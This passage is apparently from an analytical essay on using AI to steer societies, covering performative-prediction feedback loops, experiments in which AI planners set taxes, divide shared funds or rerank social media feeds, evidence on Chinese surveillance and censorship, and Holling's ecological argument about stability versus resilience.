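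Suppose a city forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge each morning, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high. A forecast of 1,000 would be exactly right, and after the first day the city uses the previous day's count as its forecast. If every 10 cars added to the forecast keep 5 away, a first forecast of 1,500 brings 750 cars, and the next counts are 1,125 and about 938, closing in on 1,000. If every 10 cars added to the forecast keep 12 away, a first forecast of 1,100 brings 880 cars, then 1,144, then about 827, and the swings keep growing until there are no more drivers to react.

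The condition concerns only how strongly people react, whatever their reasons. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts this with models that start from what people want. The result is therefore widely applicable, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, lists versions for several competing models and for people who influence one another. However, someone has to measure how strongly a real population reacts before applying the theorem to it. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they had to model how the applicants would react.

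A stable prediction can also be bad for the people concerned. Suppose a group's default rate is 5 percent plus half the rate the bank predicts, because the bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults. A prediction of 10 percent is then correct, and retraining would not change it. If the bank had charged interest as though the risk were 4 percent, only 7 percent would have defaulted, and fewer people would have lost their homes, although the bank's model would have looked less accurate.

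Better AI could estimate how people will react to a forecast and go straight to a stable one, avoiding weeks of swings in traffic on the bridge. But it might also make traffic more sensitive to the forecast. Drivers will probably follow the forecast more closely once they have learned that it is usually right, and navigation software that reroutes thousands of cars at once will respond more sharply than drivers who each decide for themselves.

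Sudden jumps are harder to handle than strong but gradual reactions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that they are common in practice and can quickly make retraining unstable. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example, which can be adapted to policing a city square. If the forecast chance of trouble is at least 50 percent, the police send a patrol and nothing happens. If it is lower, they stay away and there is trouble. Retraining on the latest result makes the forecast alternate between 100 percent and 0 forever. The forecast with the smallest average error is 50 percent, which is just high enough to send the patrol every time, so the predicted trouble never happens. A system that accounted for its own influence could settle on that forecast and keep the square quiet. To find out whether the patrol was still necessary, the system would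 have to withdraw it now and then and risk a fight.

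## What have AI planners and ranked feeds done to groups of people?

The mathematics of feedback shows how a correction can go wrong, but not how people behave when an AI sets their taxes or orders their news. Researchers have begun to study this using online games that groups play for small sums of money and software that reorders social media feeds. None of these experiments includes a steering system's full feedback loop. The AI in the games tried to maximise a quantity instead of holding it at a target, and the feed software followed the same rule every day, regardless of how people's attitudes changed.

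### A tax schedule learned by trial and error

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, simulated a small economy in which four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some workers earn more per house than others, and all work takes effort, which lowers a worker's score. At the start of each of ten tax years, an AI planner sets the rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner all learn by trial and error guided by a score, a method called reinforcement learning.

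In one version, the planner's score was equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy with 900 coins and an equality of 0.6 therefore scores 540, higher than the 500 for one with 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5. With four workers, the AI's taxes scored 12 percent higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

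The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 70. High earners in the simulation learned this kind of income shifting without being programmed to do it, and the planner still outscored the other tax systems. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each new policy during training. But that holds for a real population only if real people adapt as the simulated workers do.

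A test suggests that people don't behave like the simulated workers. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that Americans recruited online played five-minute games in groups of four, with 58 players in one batch and 57 in another. The researchers removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. Some players blocked others from the wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

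Even so, the AI's taxes did reasonably well. In the first batch of games, they roughly tied with the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, the score the planner had learned to raise, and clearly did better than no taxes. In the second batch, they beat every alternative on a different measure, which gives more weight to poorer players. But the researchers took one tax schedule from the simulation and kept it fixed during the games, so they did not test an AI that watched people and responded to them. Zheng and colleagues write that their results are not ready for use as real policy.

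### A rule that wins votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) scored an AI by the votes of people playing a game. In each round, four players receive coins, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a "referee" divides it among them. If the referee divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets 0.4 back, losing 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Under equal division, people contributed less and less as the game went on.

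One player always received 10 coins a round. The other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. The AI had to find the way of dividing the fund that would win the most votes. It practised on neural networks that imitated how earlier participants had played and voted. Groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final game. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants.

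The AI's rule won 66 percent of the votes against equal division and 61 percent against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in. The closest rival was a rule that paid people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so that giving 2 coins out of 2 counted as much as giving 10 out of 10. The AI's rule won only 54.5 percent against this one, and had no reliable lead when the three poorer players started with just 2 coins each. The two rules were similar, but the AI's returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

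Sixty-three percent of players preferred the AI's rule to the human referees', even though the 61 referees had practised the job for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won.

The study also shows that a planner trained on idealised people can do badly with real ones. The researchers trained another AI on virtual players who cared only about their own earnings. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group ended up with less, including the poorer players. The workers in *The AI Economist* were self-interested in the same way, which is a reason to be cautious about its simulation results.

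### Keeping a shared pool alive

A team with some of the same members used an AI to manage a resource that can run out. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025), a "manager" controls a field of 200 flowers. Each round it gives flowers to four players, who decide how many to return. The number returned grows by 40 percent, but the field can never hold more than 200 flowers, and it cannot recover once it is empty.

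Suppose four players each get 50 flowers from a field of 200. Two return nothing, and the others return 14 and 28. Those 42 flowers grow to 58.8, which is the size of the field after one round. To keep the field at 200, the players would have to return about 71 percent of what they receive.

The AI's objective was to maximise the total the players kept over the whole game. In the main comparison, 160 groups played for up to 40 rounds. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, only 5 percent of the fields survived. When it gave each player flowers in proportion to what they had just returned, 60 percent survived, but never with all four players still taking part. Under that rule, anyone who once returned nothing got nothing from then on. With the AI as manager, 65 percent survived, more than half of them with all four players, and total earnings were about 150 percent higher than under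 the proportional rule. The AI's main achievement was to keep more people in the game, as a third of the fields still collapsed.

It did this by adjusting to the state of the field. When flowers were scarce, it gave more to players who returned a lot. When they were plentiful, it shared them more equally. If players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for only one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. Of the planners in these experiments, this one comes closest to negative feedback.

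The researchers then wrote a simple formula that imitated the AI. With R flowers in the field,

player's flowers = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × player's share of the last returns

where w = (R/200)²². A player who returned nothing in the last round receives 50 flowers from a full field, about 15 from a field of 190, about 4 from a field of 180 and practically none from a field of 100. In one experiment with new players, this formula produced about as much as the AI did. A retrained AI later earned somewhat more than the formula, but spread the earnings less equally.

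Players clearly preferred the formula, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand. But the researchers had explained the formula to them and said only that the AI aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible, so some of the preference may have been for the explanation. The result still supports the more modest proposals for steering, because the AI's main contribution was a rule that people could read and then use without the AI. Koster and colleagues likewise hope that such systems will inform policymakers rather than replace them.

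*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the idea to networks in which players exchange resources with their neighbours, but all the players are simulated, so it adds no evidence about people.

### Rearranging who meets whom

An AI can also change whom people interact with, without changing their payments. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, recruited 768 people to play in groups of 16. Each player was linked to some of the others, who were their neighbours. In every round, a player either paid 0.05 per neighbour to give each of them 0.10, or helped nobody. An AI trained to maximise cooperation then suggested links to add or cut, and the players could refuse.

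About 70 percent of players helped at the start. After 15 rounds, 43 percent helped in groups whose links never changed and 78 percent in groups with the AI. Part of this difference came from giving people new neighbours, since 57 percent helped when the suggestions were random. A rule that separated helpful players from free riders did little better, at 61 percent.

The AI used a surprisingly gentle method. It moved free riders into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of helpful players, rather than isolating them, and many of them began to help. On average, free riders never earned less than the people who helped them, which a planner in a real city would have to defend to the helpful residents.

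This kind of steering may not need a planner with information about everybody. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed simple bots among 1,024 people in 64 networks. The bots had only local information, but when they intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60 to 79 percent. The game was different, so the figures do not show which method works better. But they suggest that Hayek's objection to central planners applies less strongly to many small regulators.

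### Changing what people read

Social media companies already steer what people read, mainly toward whatever keeps them engaged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed showed posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and these posts made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

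In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested the effect of changing how much hostility people see in their feeds. In the summer before the 2024 presidential election, 1,256 American users of X installed software that passed their feeds through a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and distrust of people in general, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the software pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91 percent. Others saw 23 percent more flagged posts than usual.

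Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds were unaltered, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer afterward, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are uncertain, and the true benefit of the calmer feed could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4 degrees. But opposite changes to the feed moved people's feelings in opposite directions, which makes it less likely that the results were due to chance. It also means that the operator of such software could increase hostility about as easily as reduce it.

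In several earlier, larger studies, researchers working with Meta tried chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, and feeds with fewer like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarisation. These changes were probably too indirect, since a chronological feed can still be full of insults.

The longest trial is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X to an ordinary feed or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and careful reasoning. A second did the same and also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from reliable outlets of varied politics. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that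 contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

Taking the five together, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a line of 100 people past about one of them. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler toward their own. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of that growth. General trust in people also rose slightly. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms and spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X.

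Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence. For a government that wanted to prevent unrest, these findings matter more than the 1.5-degree change in warmth toward the other party. A city could move its polarisation figure toward the target and have just as many riots, because such warmth is a proxy for peace, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are linked.

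### How long the effects lasted

Most of the games lasted about half an hour, so they reveal little about how people would behave after a year. The best evidence on longer play comes from an extra experiment with the flower field, in which groups played three games in a row, or about 80 rounds. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the proportional rule, so the players had evidently not learned to exploit the AI by then. In simulations with virtual players, a field under the AI lasted 271 rounds on average, but no real group has played for that long.

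Other kinds of steering wear off quickly. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game without AI in *From self-interest to collective action*, in which the screen suggested a default amount to take from the shared pool. A modest default made people take less and a greedy one made them take more, but both effects disappeared, the modest default's sooner. People can easily learn to ignore a fixed suggestion. The flower manager may have kept its influence because it controlled what people received and responded to what they did.

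In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, people felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but a survey the day after the trial found no lasting change in either emotion. Their warmer feelings toward the other party remained that day, and nobody measured them later. Stray and colleagues surveyed people after several months, while the software was still running, and expect the effect to continue for as long as the ranking does, because users usually finish adjusting to a new feed within about three months.

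Neither trial shows what happens after the software is removed. If the old hostility returns within weeks, a city that calmed its residents this way would have to keep the system running to keep the benefit. If it doesn't return, whoever controls a feed for a few months could change public opinion for much longer.

### What people knew, and who chose the goal

All of these studies used volunteers, who could withdraw much more easily than the residents of a city steered by an AI could. But people who agree to an experiment may not know what the AI is doing. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers had told them only the essentials, so that they would not give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Stray and colleagues also kept participants from knowing which feed they had.

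This is good scientific practice, but it leaves out the case that matters most for a democratic proposal, in which people know what the feed is for. Citizens who had voted for a calmer feed might discount what they read or look for angrier posts elsewhere. The games are more encouraging on this point. The flower formula worked with players who had read an explanation of it, participants in the tax game could see the tax rates on their screens, and players in the study by McKee and colleagues could refuse any suggestion.

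Researchers chose the goal in nearly every case, whether it was total earnings, cooperation or warmth toward political opponents. Stray and colleagues held a competition that let others propose ranking methods, but a panel of academics judged it. Even a neutral definition can affect people unequally. The eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues used to flag posts apply equally to both parties, yet the model flagged 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent in Democrats'. A government that used the same definition would have to explain why it was demoting a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds.

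The voting game is a partial exception, because its AI was trained to satisfy the players. But the researchers chose simple majority as the standard, and players could choose only between two rules they had no part in writing. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that an AI trained in this way could help a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest building protections for minorities into its objective, and they reject "AI government".

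Alternatively, each user could set a personal target. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and the values those users said they held. A feed ranked by people's stated values would give them more control than one ranked by their clicks. It would probably do less to calm a city, though, because some people would choose an angry feed.

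### From four players to a city

The planners in these games needed a lot of practice. To build the virtual players for the flower field, the researchers first recorded 537 games with real groups. The virtual players then predicted new games very accurately, partly because a player's only decision was how many flowers to return. Residents of a city have many more choices, and a city cannot repeat a change like closing its largest factory hundreds of times to learn how they respond. The number of possible links between people also grows much faster than the number of people, from 120 in a group of 16 to about 500 billion in a city of a million.

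Players in the flower game could not talk to one another, hide their earnings, take the manager to court or vote for a new one. Players in the tax game had a little more freedom. They could walk around a map, and some used this to trap their competitors, which the simulation had not predicted. In a real tax system, people can use accountants and lobbyists, and they have far more at stake than a bonus of a few dollars.

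The feed trials had the opposite limitation. Their participants lived ordinary lives, but the software changed only the feeds of scattered individuals. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for all users, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That seems plausible, but some might instead learn to express the same contempt in words the software did not flag, much as American law schools learned to satisfy a ranking formula. A trial of scattered volunteers cannot show which response would be more common.

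None of the games included a shock from outside, such as a drought in the flower field. They show that an AI can help people co-operate in steady conditions, but not that it can keep a group stable through a crisis. That is the main reason for wanting a regulator. Researchers could test this cheaply by destroying half the flowers in round 20, without warning the players or the AI, and counting how many fields recovered.

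## Has automated surveillance made China more stable?

China's government treats social stability as a central aim and has spent heavily on digital tools to maintain it. The country therefore offers some evidence of what happens when a state pursues calm for years, and it is cited both by people who expect automated steering to work and by people who expect it to fail. Its system is only partly automated, because software finds or flags people but officials usually decide what to do about them.

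### Social credit is mostly lists

At the national level, China's social credit system consists mainly of blacklists that separate agencies keep for breaches of particular rules. The government does not give every citizen a score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, though many people outside China believe it does, and even Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote that China had announced a national scoring system. The best-known blacklist is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to pay court-ordered debts they can afford. They cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they settle the debt. Enforcing this ban requires an identity number and a shared database, but does not require AI.

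Scores for individuals come from local pilots. Suining county gave each resident 1,000 points and sorted residents into grades from A to D. Chinese newspapers compared the grades to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, also started its adults at 1,000 points. The journalist Simina Mistreanu reported in *Foreign Policy* in 2018 that residents there lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a heroism award, and that people with top grades got cheaper heating and could rent bicycles without a deposit.

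Backer (2025), a law professor, describes the original, larger ambition for social credit as a "system of systems" that would have prodded everyone toward an ideal of the good worker, parent or judge, with each judgment used as data for the next. That would have come close to a steering system. Since then the central government has spent much of its effort on regulating and standardising the scheme. In December 2020 it told agencies and local governments that they needed a legal basis to punish anyone through social credit. Two years later the state planning commission and the central bank published a draft national law, which Huld describes in *Building China's Social Credit System* as an attempt to standardise the whole scheme. China had still not enacted it in January 2026, according to *Social Credit System Development Law*, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill.

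The Communist Party and the government issued joint guidance in 2025, which Backer calls the first significant high-level statement on social credit since 2014. Late that year, two ministries issued rules on "credit repair", the clearing of bad records (Greenberg Traurig, *China Newsletter*, 2026). In March 2026, the State Council released a plan for a "comprehensive evaluation system" that covers companies, not citizens (Backer, *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, 2026). Social credit is therefore weak evidence about steering a population, since it mainly makes people pay their debts and firms follow regulations.

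### Grid workers, city platforms and censors

Other parts of the Chinese system deal more directly with unrest. Since the mid-2000s, cities have divided their neighbourhoods into "grids", often of a few hundred households, each with a worker who visits residents, settles quarrels and reports trouble. City data platforms combine these reports with camera footage and traffic data. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* points out that transport and payment systems also supply data for surveillance, but that control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. If a district is quiet, it is hard to say how much of that is due to software and how much to local workers who know the residents.

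Censorship of speech is more automated. In September 2025 a live microphone caught China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussing with Vladimir Putin how long people might live. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Software screens such material first, and human reviewers judge the ambiguous cases.

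Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, doubts that AI has made maintaining stability much cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The estimate predates the language models that might have replaced many of the human reviewers, so it is weak evidence about current costs.

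### Buying facial recognition after a protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best statistical study of whether automated surveillance prevents protest in China. It takes 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from the world's news, and matches them to contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

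Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events in a quarter, contracts rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hires were for desk jobs.

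It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, which police don't control. It affects whether a protest goes ahead, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less protest in prefectures that had already bought more AI.

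One additional standard deviation of AI bought by police cut the effect of weather favourable to unrest by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought ten extra incidents brought seven or eight. Where police had also bought cameras, the combination cut the effect by about half, although cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no detectable effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

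The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. In average weather, additional AI was associated with hardly any reduction in unrest, so the technology seems to have reduced surges of protest but barely changed its ordinary level. The counts also come from news reports, and police who are good at stopping protests may be good at keeping them out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have mostly left local unrest alone, that Radio Free Asia's counts were very similar, and that the result was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event. This answers the objection only in part, because local police could still be suppressing every kind of report.

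The pattern Beraja and colleagues found is the closest thing in China to a thermostat. Unrest rises, officials respond, and the next disturbance has less effect. But the response takes months, and it reduces people's ability to protest without addressing their grievances. In a second loop, protests may help fund the tools that stop later ones, since firms that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

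Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the western region where the state has used surveillance most harshly. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and found that it singled out people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Chinese officials say that the region has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. Few supporters of steering would want to claim this as a success, and nobody can credit it to the software, because the authorities detained perhaps a million people, mostly Uyghurs, in the same years.

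### Learning from people who keep quiet

The political scientist Eddie Yang thinks that repression weakens the AI used to carry it out. Censorship software learns from what people have written. Frightened people stop writing what they think, so the software gets fewer examples of what it has to recognise. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

A made-up case shows why collecting more data may not help. In a year of fairly open debate, 100,000 posts about rents might include 5,000 angry ones and 200 that call for a march. After some arrests, the next 100,000 posts include 50 angry ones and no calls to march. A censor who then collects another 100,000 will have 100 angry posts in total and still no calls to march.

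Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Yang used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to rate political sensitivity. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, more data of the same kind hardly improved accuracy. Uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly. The experiment used a real company's model, but it tested how well software labels posts, not whether a government keeps control in a crisis.

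Related work supports the first step of the argument. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained the same kind of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that statistical models become more accurate on common cases by becoming less accurate on rare ones, and political crises are very rare.

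Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms and more computing power will not solve the problem. That now seems to underestimate the technology and the threat it poses to freedom. Large language models are usually trained on a great deal of uncensored text, which was the remedy that worked in Yang's experiment. AiNews describes a leaked dataset, apparently made to train such a model, with instructions to flag complaints about rural poverty, corruption and labour disputes, and even historical analogies used as veiled criticism. A model of late 2026 would probably recognise most puns and code words, but it still could not detect criticism that people were too afraid to post.

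Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online and concentrated on removing posts that might bring people into the streets. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) treats this as a way out of the dilemma, since the central government can still use the internet to learn what people are unhappy about.

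Yang's findings and those of Beraja and colleagues are compatible because the two kinds of software do different jobs. Fear changes what people write but leaves their faces recognisable. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but think it is much worse at finding unknown troublemakers in a population. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. If officials make the system less sensitive, it flags fewer innocent people but misses more of the real threats.

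Anastasopoulos and Lian also call a perfect police state mathematically impossible. That may be true, but the arithmetic is less reassuring than they suggest, because at 99.99 percent accuracy the false alarms fall to about 100, few enough for officers to check by hand.

### What local officials pass on

A central government also depends on what its subordinates tell it. Chinese local officials' careers depend partly on keeping their districts calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that officials may underreport incidents when asked for stability and inflate threats when asked for vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well those systems work.

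Automation can remove some of this distortion. In a 2022 paper, the economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that recorded levels of coarse particles in China jumped by 35 percent as soon as automatic monitors reporting directly to the central government replaced readings that local officials could alter. Officials in Xi'an then stuffed cotton gauze into some of the monitors, and a court convicted them in 2017. The monitors were still a clear improvement, and a government could reasonably hope for something similar from cameras that count crowds. But protests are harder to measure than dust, because someone has to decide whether forty people outside a bank are protesters or customers.

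Local officials can also use surveillance tools for their own purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest, their codes turned red. The city's disciplinary authority later said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of those responsible. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health-code data would have mistaken the protest for an outbreak of disease.

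### What approval surveys can measure

The charge that surveillance merely suppresses Chinese citizens is weaker if they want to live under such systems. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online in 2018 and found that 80 percent approved of social credit and only 1 percent disapproved. Approval was highest among older, richer and better-educated people and city dwellers, many of whom saw the schemes as a way to get benefits and to make business more honest. But most respondents had used a commercial scheme, such as the one run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and only 7 percent said they belonged to a government one, so many may have been approving of something like a loyalty card.

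People's answers also depend on what they have been allowed to learn. In an experiment published in 2022, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told some of 750 Chinese college students that the state could use social credit for repression, and those students' support for the system fell significantly. Telling students that the system kept social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it before. *Censoring the Small Stuff* proposes that few Chinese people object to censorship partly because censors also remove gossip and other harmless material, which makes censorship seem normal and less like a way to silence critics.

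Fear may also lead people to overstate their support for the Communist Party in surveys. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried to measure this effect in a study published in 2024. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that no answer revealed a view on any one statement. Some respondents got an additional statement supporting the party. For example, if the average count were 2.0 without that statement and 2.6 with it, about 60 percent of people would agree with it. The study estimated support at between 50 and 70 percent by this method, compared with more than 90 percent when respondents were asked directly.

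It would be wrong to subtract the same amount from Kostka's 80 percent, because admitting to disliking social credit is much less dangerous than admitting to disliking the party. Some of the approval is surely real, since blacklists help citizens who are owed money by punishing people who cheat their creditors. But the surveys cannot show how much approval would remain after an open debate, and majority support for punishing bad debtors does not imply support for cameras that identify protesters.

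### Protest, legitimacy and survival

The same survey experiments suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime. That fits the weather study, and makes it hard to infer from a lack of protest that people are content. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people hide what they want because everyone else seems to want something different. Farrell notes that rulers who silence their critics may be surprised by a sudden revolt, as East Germany's were.

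The protests of November 2022 were a small test of whether surveillance had made China more stable. After nearly three years of strict pandemic controls, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text to censor. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls, and the police detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a surveillance state that had lost control. One could as easily call the state resilient, because it changed a failing policy within weeks and remained in power. The protests were also only one of the pressures on the government, since the controls were badly damaging the economy and failing to stop the virus. Cameras and health codes did not prevent the protests, and the government may have learned something from the protests that it had not learned from its data.

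Protests have continued since then. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has recorded thousands of incidents since it began counting in June 2022, many of them over unpaid wages and unfinished housing. Most are small and local and pose little threat to the party.

Whether AI makes the regime last longer is a separate question, and a decade of data is too little to answer it with much confidence. Suppose the chance of collapse was 1 percent a year without the technology and is 0.5 percent with it. The regime would then have about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten years without AI and a 95 percent chance with it, so it would probably survive either way. The party had also ruled for more than sixty years before police could buy facial recognition in large quantities. Xi has led it since 2012, so there has been no change of leader since the new tools came into wide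 use.

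## Does preventing small disturbances cause larger ones?

A quiet decade may mean that the causes of unrest have gone, or that they are building up where nobody measures them. Critics of steering often assume the second. They argue that a regulator that removes small, everyday disturbances makes a society less able to survive a large one. This does happen in some systems, but only if something builds up while the regulator keeps things calm. The evidence for such a build-up is much better for forests and banks than for politics. (Bode's integral describes a different trade-off, which needs no build-up.)

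### Holling's forest

The ecologist C. S. Holling gave the argument its scientific form in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He used "stability" to mean a system's ability to return quickly to equilibrium after a disturbance, with little fluctuation. Holling contrasted stability with resilience, the ability to absorb change and still persist. "Steadiness" is a clearer name for stability in this sense, since "stable" has many other meanings.

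One of Holling's main examples is a forest in eastern Canada that is far from steady. The spruce budworm, an insect, is extremely rare most of the time, but in six outbreaks since the early 1700s it has destroyed much of the mature balsam fir. Between outbreaks the fir crowds the spruce and birch, and each outbreak gives those trees room to recover. Holling argued that without the outbreaks, the fir would eventually drive out the spruce and birch.

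He pictured the forces acting on such a system as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side, starting partway up. A marble rolling near the bottom always comes back, but one that rolls high enough to reach the gap falls out and settles somewhere else. The shape of the bowl near the bottom determines how steady the system is, while the height of the gap determines how resilient it is. Someone who watches only the marble's small movements cannot tell how high the gap is.

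The annual catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan stayed at around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. It rose for four years and then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout was almost extinct there. The sea lamprey, a predator that had spread after a canal was built, probably triggered the collapse, although there were still very few lampreys when it began. Holling thought that heavy fishing had left the trout so vulnerable that some other shock would have wiped them out if the lamprey had not. The National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) makes the same point about any policy that fixes a constant yield of fish, cattle, wood or water.

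The trout are a weaker example than the forest, because nobody was suppressing natural swings and the fishing itself did harm. But they show that output can stay steady while resilience shrinks. Holling acknowledged that his sample of cases was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, used the idea to warn about government. By "pathology" they meant the loss of resilience that follows when managers narrow a system's natural range of variation. The problem gets worse because control works at first. The managing agency then loses sight of its original purpose, drops research and monitoring, and concentrates on controlling more efficiently. People also make investments that depend on the control, so they demand more of it.

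Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, sets out the theory step by step because earlier writers had stated it loosely. He repeats the political scientist James Scott's example of German foresters who planted a single species of conifer and lost many of the forest's birds, ants and spiders. The foresters put up nesting boxes, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren looked after, and brought back the spiders, but kept planting one species.

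Cox also gives reasons not to condemn control in general. Holling and Meffe themselves accepted that people benefit from much of it. Pursuing a single goal can even protect the rest of a system, as when a law protecting one animal preserves the habitat it needs. The theory therefore needs a way to tell harmful control from useful control.

### Twenty small fires or one large one

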